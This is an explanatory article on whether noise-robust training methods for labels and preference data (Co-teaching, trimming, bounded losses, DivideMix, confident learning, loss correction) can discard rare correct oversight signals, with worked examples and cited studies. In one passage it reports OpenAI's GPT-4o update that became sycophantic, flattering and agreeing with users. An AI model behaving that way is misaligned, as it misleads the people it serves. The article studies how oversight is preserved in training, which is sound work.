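# Can methods that protect training from noisy feedback erase rare but important oversight signals?

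## What is robust reweighting, and which oversight signals are at stake?

Robust reweighting is a family of techniques for training a machine-learning model on data that contains mistakes. The training program gives every example a weight and lowers the weight of examples that look wrong, and the strictest versions drop them altogether. AI developers have good reason to want this because much of what steers a modern language model is human judgment in the form of labels, rankings and corrections (oversight signals), and the people who supply it get tired, misread things and disagree. But the training program can't detect mistaken judgments directly and can only measure which ones are unusual.

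Suppose a patient with a large, painless gallstone asks a chatbot whether to leave it alone. The developer collects two answers, a fluent, reassuring one and a plainer one that advises seeing a surgeon. A thousand raters pick the reassuring answer, but one specialist picks the other and marks the reassuring one as dangerous, because gallstones over three centimetres are more likely to cause cancer later. The vote count doesn't show that the specialist is right.

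The case is invented but based on a real study. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) put 100 real patient questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT and had three specialists in the relevant field check each answer. Exactly one of the three specialists flagged potentially harmful advice in 15 answers, and two did in one more. The patients in the study rated the flagged answers as highly as the rest, and the paper gives the gallstone risk as an example of something a layperson could not be expected to know. (The specialists flagged advice from doctors on a web forum about three times as often.) A majority vote among the specialists would have discarded the warnings on 15 of the 16 flagged answers, though some of those warnings may have been mistakes.

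Other medical comparisons support this. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of drug advice, three evaluators of differing experience agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on which answers contained factual errors (0.49). Broad agreement about a preference is therefore weak evidence that nobody missed an error.

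### Labels, loss and weights

A label is the answer on record for a training example, such as "cat" for a photograph or "harmful" for a chatbot's reply. The loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label, so a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. At each training step, the program computes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that would raise the loss fastest, and moves those numbers slightly in the opposite direction.

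Ordinary training counts every example equally, while robust reweighting minimizes a weighted sum of the losses. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) write this sum as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, where f₁ is the loss on the first example and w₁ is its weight. An example with weight zero contributes nothing to any training step. Algorithms set the weights in different ways, but many use the loss itself and treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label.

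### From comparisons to a trained model

People find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, so developers usually ask for comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

The standard way to turn picks into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

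P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. The formula allows for raters who sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, but it can't represent two groups of raters who reliably want different things, because each answer has a single score.

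A reward model is a network that learns these scores from preference pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's pick. After training, the developer has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model instead of asking raters, and adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Errors in the preference pairs affect the scores and, through them, the language model.

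Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly, without the separate scorer. To compute an answer's reward, it divides the probability the current model assigns to the answer by the probability a frozen earlier copy assigns to it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair of answers, which falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one.

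In the gallstone case, a thousand picks favor the reassuring answer and only the specialist's goes against it. If nothing else constrains the scores, training under these formulas settles at a reward gap that gives the reassuring answer a 1,000-in-1,001 chance of winning. Each majority pick then has a loss of about 0.001 and the specialist's has a loss of 6.9, so ranking the pairs by loss puts the specialist's first.

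By this point, ordinary training has led the model to favour the majority's answer over the specialist's, but the specialist's correction still influences the model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pairs the model ranks most wrongly have the most influence on it. At the reward gap above, the specialist's pair has a thousand times the influence of any single opposing pair. If other specialists object to similar answers elsewhere in the data, the effects of their corrections add up. Giving these pairs zero weight prevents that. Wang and colleagues are concerned instead about mislabelled pairs, which are often also among those the model ranks most wrongly, where the standard loss gives them the most influence.

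### Where the figure of 20 to 40 percent comes from

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much harm such errors do. They trained a large reward model, treated its preferences as correct, reversed a chosen share of them, and used the result to train a smaller language model with DPO on summarization and dialogue. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before DPO. When the noise rate was below 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but made the model worse at 50%. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its data, did not help, but filtering out low-confidence pairs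 did for some types of noise. These results support protecting training from noise, at least where noise is heavy.

The amount of noise in real preference data is less clear than the literature suggests. Wang and colleagues say that "usually" 20% to 40% of the data is noisy. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range for pairs that may be "corrupted or inconsistent". Both cite Gao and colleagues. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites seven papers for the range, but these are Gao and colleagues and the six papers used to compile their table of noise rates, so all three estimates rely on the same evidence.

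That table has one row for human raters, with a noise rate of 19% to 37%. The other rows cover AI judges and reward models. The human row comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in which 58 people compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Gao and colleagues call them crowd workers, but most were graduate students, and the original paper counts them as experts. Two randomly chosen judges agreed on 81% of votes excluding ties and 63% including them, and the table's noise rates are the remaining 19% and 37%. Nobody established which judge was right, so these are rates of disagreement between people, and the 37% counts "tie" against "A is better" as a disagreement.

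The rate at which judges disagree differs from the rate at which they err. If every pair had one right answer and two judges erred independently, each with probability e, they would disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 19% would then imply an error rate of about 11%, which is within the 5% to 20% range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for most real annotation noise. The true error rate could be higher, because two judges who make the same mistake, such as missing the gallstone risk, still agree with each other.

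Labels can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless ranking. That rate is within the familiar range, even though no careless raters were involved. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied real disagreements in two datasets, where raters diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs. In the samples examined by hand, answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and errors in the answers, which some raters may have overlooked or forgiven, in 14% and 24%.

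The noise rate matters when choosing how much data to filter out. Liang and colleagues recommend discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, and they attribute the good results of that setting to a noise rate of 20% to 30%, citing Gao and colleagues. If a dataset's true noise rate is 11%, nearly half of the discarded pairs will be correct, even if the filter catches every error. Liang and colleagues also warn that fixing the share in advance risks over-filtering.

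### Three kinds of rare signal

Losing correct pairs is often harmless. A dataset with ten thousand comparisons that favour clear writing can spare a few hundred. The loss matters when the pairs contain information that the rest of the data does not, and it matters in different ways for minority-group feedback, novel edge cases and rare safety-critical corrections.

Minority-group feedback comes from people whose judgments differ consistently from those of most raters, such as members of a religious community assessing jokes about their faith. In such cases, there may be no single right answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. Group differences in how people read an ambiguous text are systematic. Developers can often name the group in advance if the dataset records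 who made each judgment.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, notes that few preference datasets include several judgments per item and record who made each one. In one that does, Jha compared crowd workers with screened experts and found that the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items where each pool agreed internally. Yet both pools ranked the six models in exactly the same order. Experts are not a demographic minority, but the result shows that a consistent difference between groups can be invisible in overall rankings. The harm from losing such feedback is a model that serves some people consistently worse while its average score barely changes.

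A novel edge case is a request or behaviour that nobody foresaw when writing the rating instructions. It may have a right answer that the judges have not yet worked out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that people form judgments about unfamiliar questions on the spot, and that these judgments carry some information but are unstable. They want developers to exclude or downweight responses that don't reflect a real preference. They also object to the current practice of filtering out items with high disagreement as low quality, because it removes truly complex cases too.

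The choice of which raters to exclude has large effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. No one can list in advance which edge cases to protect, because the cases at issue are unforeseen. Missing one may do little harm at first but a great deal once that kind of case becomes common.

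Rare safety-critical corrections usually concern questions of fact, such as whether a large gallstone raises the risk of cancer. Developers can name the categories of some of these corrections in advance. Ren and colleagues give the example of emergency vehicles, which seldom appear in the training data for self-driving cars but must be recognized with very high accuracy. Other corrections appear only as vague complaints.

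OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an oversight signal that the company overrode. Before an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Test users liked the update, standard evaluations looked good, and none of the evaluations used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI also believes that the training changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. People made the launch decision after weighing the testers' warning, and no noise filter was involved. A filter that discounts outlying judgments would override such warnings automatically, pair by pair, and in a medical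 setting wrongly discounting even one judgment can injure someone.

A judgment can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, the gallstone correction is safety-critical, comes from a small group of judges, and may be the first of its kind in the data.

In 2018, Ren and colleagues identified a conflict between methods for noisy labels and methods for rare classes. The former favour examples with low loss, which are more likely to have correct labels, while the latter favour examples with high loss, which are more likely to come from the minority class. Data that is both noisy and unbalanced violates the assumptions of both. An overall score is a poor way to tell when protection against errors also removes rare signals. If 100 of 100,000 preference pairs are rare safety corrections, a filter can delete all 100 while removing only 0.1% of the data. A better measure is the retention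 rate, the share of correctly labelled examples of a given kind that keep their weight after filtering.

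## How do robust methods decide which examples to discount?

Most methods for robust training discount examples whose loss is high early in training. Neural networks tend to fit common patterns first and individual wrong labels later, so for a while mislabeled examples have higher loss. The best-known methods date from 2016 to 2020, and newer ones build on them. *ChronoSelect* (2025) says that a vast number of algorithms rely on the assumption that low-loss examples have correct labels.

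### Common patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) documented the effect in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they trained a network on real images for one epoch (one pass through the training data) and repeated this from 100 random starting points. The network classified many images correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples shrank to what chance would produce. They concluded that networks quickly learn simple patterns that many images share, so images that fit those patterns are easy. The hard images still had their original labels, so a high loss after one epoch did not imply a wrong label.

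*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) describes the same order when some labels are wrong: networks tend to learn the consistent structure first and fit the wrong labels later. The study mainly uses MNIST, a standard test dataset of handwritten digits. Suppose a picture of a seven is labeled "one", and early in training the network gives "seven" a probability of 95% and "one" 1%. The loss for the label "one" is then 4.6, compared with 0.05 for the correct label.

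The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) uses gradients to explain why networks learn correct labels more readily than random wrong ones. Correctly labelled images of sevens push the network's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. Sevens with random wrong labels push in many different directions, so their effects largely cancel out. But if most mislabelled sevens are labelled "one", their effects also add up, and the network learns the error as it would a real pattern.

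Networks can also fit wrong labels faster than correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a slight difference of this kind early in training, when networks were learning to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for the early loss of a two-layer network. In a complete table of such sums, every answer appears exactly once for each value of the first number, so knowing only one number doesn't help predict the answer. Random labels repeat some answers by chance for the same first number, and those repeats are easier to fit than the rule for addition.

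Liu and Lu saw the same reversal on MNIST when they computed each training step from the whole dataset. This suggests that early training favours whatever regularity is easiest to fit, which is often but not always correct. The result doesn't refute robust methods, since most of them use small random batches.

### Small-loss selection

The simplest way to use the effect is to train only on examples with low loss. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) turned this into an influential method in *Co-teaching*. It trains two networks with the same design but different random starting values. Training proceeds in mini-batches, in their case 128 examples at a time:

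1. Each network computes its own loss on every example in the mini-batch.
2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss, up to a fixed share of the batch.
3. The networks swap selections, and each takes a training step on the examples that the other one selected.
4. After each epoch the program lowers the share to keep, until it equals one minus the noise rate.

The share of examples kept in epoch T is R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1), where τ is the noise rate. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the share falls by 4.5 percentage points per epoch and stays at 55% from the tenth epoch on. Each network then learns from about 70 of the 128 examples. Selected examples have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.

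The gradual schedule follows from the early-learning effect. Early in training, the networks' losses reveal little about which labels are wrong, and wrong labels do little harm. The program has to exclude the wrong labels before the networks begin to memorize them. The swap addresses a different problem, which is that a network that selects its own training data reinforces its mistakes. Training on a wrong label lowers that label's loss, so the network is more likely to select it again. Two networks with different starting values make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

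When half the labels in MNIST were wrong at random, ordinary training reached 66% accuracy and Co-teaching reached 91%. In a harder test, Han and colleagues changed 45% of each digit's labels to a single other digit. Ordinary training reached 57%, a method in which a network effectively selects its own examples reached 81%, and Co-teaching reached 88%.

To check the selection, Han and colleagues measured label precision, the share of selected examples whose labels are correct. Precision doesn't count the correct examples that the filter throws away. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong and a filter drops 40 examples, including all 20 errors. Its precision is 100%, but it keeps only 60 of the 80 correct examples, a retention rate of 75%. If the 20 correct examples it dropped were the only ones of their kind, the retention rate for that kind would be zero.

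Co-teaching also needs the noise rate, which Han and colleagues knew because they had added the noise themselves. They suggest estimating it from validation data when it is unknown. The rate varies widely in real image collections. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) lists estimates from 8% for animal photographs labelled by trained students to 38.5% for clothing pictures labelled from the text on shopping sites. A developer who assumes 38.5% when the true rate is 8% will discard at least 30 correct examples in every 100.

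### Trimming

Trimming applies the same idea to a whole dataset at once. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) start from an old goal in statistics, finding the model and the fixed-size subset of the data that together give the lowest total loss. Searching every subset would take far too long, so they fit a model to the data, drop the examples with the highest loss and fit a new model to the rest. They then rank the whole dataset by loss again and repeat. An example dropped in one round can return in the next if the new model fits it better.

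Trimming recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised accuracy from 62% to 81% when 40% of the labels were systematically wrong. Training on only the correct labels gave 90%. The benefit was smaller when 10% of the labels were wrong at random. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on CIFAR-10 but did not improve on a small sample of MNIST, where ordinary training scored 92.5%, trimming slightly more than the true noise rate scored 92.4%, and trimming 15 percentage points more than the noise rate scored 90.3%.

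Shen and Sanghavi also prove a theorem about data that mixes several groups, each of which follows its own rule. If trimming keeps a smaller share of the data than one group contributes, and the model starts close enough to that group's rule, trimming moves the model towards that rule, up to a small error from random noise. The theorem covers linear regression with normally distributed inputs, which is far simpler than a language model, but it doesn't require the other groups' answers to be wrong. If 70% of raters follow one standard and 30% follow another, a program that keeps 65% of the data can settle on the majority standard and treat the other raters' judgments as errors.

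Shen and Sanghavi found something similar with image generators. They mixed 80% handwritten digits with 20% pictures of clothing and designated the clothing as the bad data, although the only thing wrong with it was that it was in the minority. After five rounds, the algorithm had selected only digits, and the generator produced only digits.

Trimming by loss can remove a small group of examples even when they agree with each other. In a test of a data-poisoning attack, Shen and Sanghavi put a watermark on about 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images in their training data and gave them all the same wrong label. After ordinary training, the network in one case gave the attacker's label to 97.5% of new watermarked images. Trimming 2% of the data, with training stopped early in most rounds, cut this to 0.1%. But a few hundred consistent safety corrections could have the same loss profile as the poisoned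 images, and trimming would then remove them too.

### Bounded losses

A program can also reduce an example's influence without dropping it. The ordinary loss, −ln p (cross-entropy), where p is the model's probability for the recorded label, has a slope of −1/p. That slope is steepest for the examples that the model fits worst. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, replace it with

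L = (1 − p^q) / q

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The slope of this loss is −p^(q−1), which equals p^q × (−1/p). The new gradient is therefore the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, and this factor acts as the example's weight. With q = 0.7, the weight is 0.93 when p is 0.9, 0.62 when p is 0.5 and 0.04 when p is 0.01. The loss itself can never exceed 1/q, or about 1.4, while −ln p has no upper limit.

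As q approaches 0, the formula approaches ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it becomes 1 − p, which gives hard examples no extra emphasis. That setting resists random errors best but learns very slowly. On clean data with 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu found that training with q = 1 peaked at 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They recommend an intermediate q because much of what a network needs to learn comes from examples it currently gets wrong.

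In the gallstone case, the specialist's pair can balance a thousand opposing pairs under ordinary training because it has a thousand times the influence of each. With q = 0.7 at the same reward gap, it has only about eight times the influence. The opposing pairs then widen the gap until the specialist's answer has roughly a one in ten billion chance of winning, compared with one in 1,001 under ordinary training, so the correction has almost no effect even though it remains in the training data.

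Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version whose gradient is zero when p is at or below a cutoff, which they set at 0.5. For a preference pair, that would exclude every judgment the model currently contradicts. They warn that the cutoff excludes too many examples at the start of training, when most probabilities are still low.

*Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argues against discarding high-loss examples, because they may be correct or still contain useful information. It borrows weight rules from robust statistics, such as ε/(ε + loss). With ε = 2, an example with a loss of 0.1 keeps 95% of its weight and one with a loss of 6.9 keeps 22%. The method alternates between excluding high-loss examples and including them at reduced weight, and it doesn't need to know the noise rate. A rare correct example gets repeated chances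 to influence the model, though always fewer than a common one.

### Filtering and relabelling

A filter that removes a fixed share of examples removes that share even from clean data. *DivideMix*, by Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), instead uses the losses to estimate the split between correct and incorrect labels. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs of ordinary training, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the distribution of losses. It takes the curve with the lower average to represent correct labels and the other to represent errors. For each example, it then computes w, the probability that the example's loss belongs to the lower-average curve.

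If w is at least 0.5, the program blends the recorded label with the network's own prediction, in proportions w and 1 − w. Suppose a photograph has the label "dog", w is 0.6, and the network gives "dog" 10% and "cat" 90%. The new training target is 64% dog and 36% cat, which a further step sharpens towards the larger value. If w is below 0.5, the program keeps the photograph but replaces its label with the average prediction of two networks. As in Co-teaching, each network uses the split that the other produced.

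Relabelling a rare correct label can be worse than deleting it, because the example then trains the model to give the answer that the label was meant to correct.

The split also depends on errors being scattered. When Li and colleagues mislabeled 40% of the examples in some classes as a similar class, such as deer as "horse", the network learned many of the errors during the warm-up. Most losses were then close to zero, and the two curves could no longer separate wrong labels from correct ones. Penalizing overconfident predictions during the warm-up spread the losses out and made the wrong labels easier to separate.

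Confident learning needs more than a high loss to reject a label. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) splits the data into four parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the other three, so no model has memorized the labels it checks. It then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give that class across the examples labeled with it. The method counts a label as an error if the probability of a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method uses the most probable one.

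In their example, a picture of a dog has the label "fox". The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, which is above the dog threshold of 0.8, and "fox" 0.2, so the method rejects the label. If the model had given "dog" 0.5 and spread the rest over other animals, the loss on "fox" would be the same, but the method would keep the label. The threshold offers some protection to novel cases that leave the model unsure, but none when the model is confidently wrong, as it would be about the gallstone.

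The thresholds also help rare classes. A model usually gives common classes higher probabilities, and using a separate average for each class corrects for that. If filtering removes many examples of a class, the remaining ones count for more. But each threshold applies to a whole class, so an unusual group within a large class is judged by the same threshold as the rest of that class.

In confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the particular example. Some of the labels they flag are debatable. For example, they estimate that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are mislabeled "projectile", although a missile is a projectile. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning flags in CIFAR-10 do not match the ones people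 recognize.

### Modelling the errors instead

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes loss correction, which accounts for people's labeling mistakes with a noise transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. In forward correction, the model predicts the true label, the program uses the table to convert that prediction into a forecast of the recorded label, and the loss compares this forecast with the record. Backward correction applies the inverse of the table to the losses so that the errors cancel out on average, but it performed less well in the paper's tests.

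Suppose raters mark 20% of harmful replies as safe and 5% of safe replies as harmful. The model gives a reply a 1% chance of being harmful, but the recorded label is "harmful". The method assigns that label a probability of 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.75%, because false alarms alone would produce it about one time in twenty. This correction lowers the loss from 4.6 to 2.9 and reduces the example's gradient to 13% of the ordinary one. The method therefore reduces the influence of surprising labels, even though it never ranks or discards them. *Label Noise* (2023), a paper on forward correction, likewise treats corrected losses and several other robust losses as one family.

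Here, though, the reduction depends on the type of error. If raters never mark safe replies as harmful, the forecast is 0.80 × p. The constant factor drops out of the gradient, so a "harmful" label keeps its full weight however surprising it is. A developer who knows that false alarms are rare can therefore protect safety corrections while still accounting for harmful replies that raters miss.

This only works if the table is right. Patrini and colleagues prove that, with the correct table and unlimited data, the best model under the corrected loss is the same as the best model on clean labels. In practice, the developer has to estimate the table. Their method finds an example of each class that the model classifies with high confidence and estimates how often such examples receive other labels. They identify this estimate as the bottleneck. In the Co-teaching experiments, forward correction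 scored 98.8% on MNIST with 20% random errors, better than Co-teaching's 97.3%. When 45% of each digit's labels were changed to one other digit, it scored 0.24%, well below the 10% or so expected from random guessing, so the method was getting the digits systematically wrong.

A table of error rates that is right on average can still be wrong for particular cases. Raters may raise false alarms rarely on familiar questions but often on new ones, and a single table applies one rate to both. Zhang and Sabuncu also point out that a network large enough to memorize its training data can reach the lowest corrected loss by fitting every recorded label, errors included, just as it would without the correction. To limit this, *Label Noise* sets a minimum for the training loss, because a model that predicts the true label probabilities cannot reach zero loss on noisy labels.

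### The rules side by side

In the table, p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.

| Method | Weight of an example | What the developer must supply | What happens to a correct label with high loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 1 for the lowest losses in each mini-batch, 0 for the rest | The noise rate | It drops out of that training step and can return if its loss falls |
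| Iterative trimming | 1 for the lowest losses in the dataset, 0 for the rest | The share to keep | It drops out for a whole round and can return if the next model fits it |
| Generalized cross-entropy | p^q | The value of q, plus a cutoff for the truncated version | It keeps a small weight, or none below the cutoff |
| DivideMix | w for the recorded label and 1 − w for the prediction; 0 for the recorded label if w is under 0.5 | The warm-up length, a threshold and a small validation set for tuning | The networks' prediction partly or wholly replaces it |
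| Confident learning | 0 for rejected labels; the rest share a weight within each class | Predictions from models that did not train on the example | It stays if the model is unsure and goes if the model is confident of another class |
| Forward correction | No explicit weight; the gradient shrinks if false labels of that type are common | The transition matrix, or data from which to estimate it | It keeps full weight if the matrix rules out false labels of that type, and less otherwise |

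## Why can a rare correct example look like an error?

A high loss doesn't show whether the model or the recorded label is wrong. Suppose raters pick the wrong answer 11% of the time, and the model gives one rater's pick a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If the model's probabilities are reliable for prompts of this kind, the pick has only an 8% chance of being right. If its predictions on such prompts are no more accurate than a coin toss, the pick has an 89% chance of being right, even though the loss is the same. Models tend to be least reliable on kinds of example they have seldom seen, so a high loss is the weakest evidence of a wrong label when the example is rare.

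### Two worlds with the same data

Statisticians often describe contaminated data with a formula that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each example comes from a distribution P with probability 1 − e and from another distribution Q with probability e, so the data as a whole follow

(1 − e)P + eQ

Usually P is the truth, Q is corruption, and the aim is to learn P. But the formula describes equally well a population with no errors, where a share e of people or situations really follows Q. The aim is then to learn the whole mixture.

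Suppose 2% of the judgments in a dataset favour cautious medical advice and the rest favour reassurance. The 2% could come from raters who misread the instructions, or from specialists who know something the other raters don't. If both groups would have made the same picks on the same prompts, the dataset would be identical in either case. A training rule that uses only the data has to treat the 2% the same way in both cases, so a rule that would discard the misreadings would also discard the specialists' judgments.

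A compromise doesn't help much. If the right answers in the two worlds are a distance d apart, any output is at least d/2 from one of them. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because the two worlds would keep producing the same data.

This argument rules out a method that works in every case, but some methods may still work in practice. Careless mistakes usually vary, while specialists tend to agree with one another, so the data look different depending on whether the rare labels are mistakes or specialists' correct judgments. The two can't be distinguished when the mistakes are also consistent, or when there are too few examples to show a pattern.

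*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a similar limit for label noise. When the noise rate can vary from example to example, learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. The unavoidable worst-case error is proportional to the average noise rate, and ordinary training already achieves the best possible guarantee. A robust method can therefore improve on that guarantee only with assumptions about the errors.

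*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) argues that unknown noise rates cause trouble even when they depend only on the true label. Suppose raters mark 40% of a certain kind of reply as harmful. If they make no mistakes, 60% of those replies are safe, and the best single label is "safe". If they miss 40% of harmful replies but never mark a safe one as harmful, two-thirds of the replies are harmful, and the best label is "harmful".

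Distinguishing a rare correct example from an error requires information beyond the prompts and picks, such as a trusted set of carefully checked labels, knowledge of which mistakes raters make, a record of who made each judgment, or a second independent opinion. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) adds a confidence score for each label, which makes noise that varies by example tractable. With ten classes, 100 numbers describe noise that depends only on the class, but noise that varies by example takes 100 functions of the input, and an image can have a million dimensions.

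Real label noise varies by example. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a statistical test that found such variation in Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs. It also reports that methods that select which examples to train on can do considerably worse on this noise than on evenly spread noise, because they confuse correct labels with wrong ones.

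### When a robust rule has to ignore honest reports

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that protection can make training worse even when nobody is misbehaving. In federated learning, many devices (clients) train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server, which combines them. Some clients may be faulty or malicious and send anything. The server doesn't know which ones, so it uses a combining rule that tolerates up to a chosen number of them.

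With ten clients and a tolerance of three, the rule has to meet a condition for every possible set of seven reports, since any three clients could be the bad ones. The squared distance between its output and the average of the seven must be at most κ times their variance, where κ is a fixed number. The proof then needs only a few steps:

1. Seven clients report 0 and three report 1.
2. The seven zeros have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.
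3. However large κ is, κ times zero is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0.
4. If all ten clients are honest, the correct average is 0.3.

The trimmed mean, for example, is a common rule that drops the three highest and three lowest reports and averages the remaining four, which are all 0. The rule is working as designed, because any rule that always returns the value seven clients agree on, whatever the other three send, must ignore those three even when they are honest.

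Chen and colleagues also show that with n clients, of which f are actually bad, a rule that tolerates f̂ bad clients can have a squared error of at least f̂ / (n − f − f̂) times the variance of the honest reports. In the example, this is 3/7 of 0.21, or 0.09, which corresponds to an error of 0.3. Raising the tolerance to four increases the fraction from 3/7 to 4/6. The bound on the error also rises with the variance, so it is largest where honest clients differ most.

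They tested this by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. When the clients held very different mixes of images and none was bad, accuracy fell from 65.6% without protection to 48.5% with a tolerance of four and 43.4% with a tolerance of seven. When the clients held similar mixes, it fell only from 80.2% to 77.9%. The model still needed protection against attackers. With four bad clients and very different mixes, accuracy was 10.0% without protection, no better than guessing, and 54.6% with a tolerance of four.

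The theorem covers averages of numerical reports, and training a reward model on preference pairs is more complicated. But a developer working with raters instead of clients faces the same choice of tolerance. Setting it too low lets bad raters do a lot of damage, while setting it too high does the most harm when raters have honest reasons to disagree.

### Why one-off examples can be worth learning

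Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that discarding unusual examples is often risky, even when nobody can tell the useful ones from the useless ones. In the paper's model, data come from many small subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and it may not predict well on one until it has seen at least one example from it.

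A dataset of n examples will contain exactly one example from some subpopulations. Some of these subpopulations have a true frequency of about 1/n, so learning that example's label will help with roughly one in n future cases. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again, and learning their labels is nearly useless. One example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so a learner has to learn both to get the useful labels.

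To learn such a label, the model has to memorize it. Feldman defines memorization as the probability that a trained model gives an example its recorded label, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. A score near 1 means nothing else in the data would have led the model to that label. Confident learning checks labels with models that did not train on them, so it is likely to flag an example with a high memorization score as a possible error.

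Feldman's main theorem puts a cost on failing to fit these examples. Leaving aside subpopulations that appear more than once, it states that

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected true frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In one calculation, there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and τ₁ is at least 0.47/n. In a problem with ten classes, a learner that fails to fit the one-offs makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, which errs about 15% of the time.

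Ignoring one-off examples adds almost no error if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n. The added error also depends on whether the learner is given each subpopulation's frequency. In another of Feldman's examples, half of the data come from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from far rarer ones. A learner given the frequencies could skip the rarer subpopulations with almost no added error, but one that lacks them and fits only half of the dataset has an error rate over 13 percentage points higher than necessary.

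Limiting memorization can also add more error for smaller groups. Feldman compares two groups with equally varied data, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. The same limit adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one.

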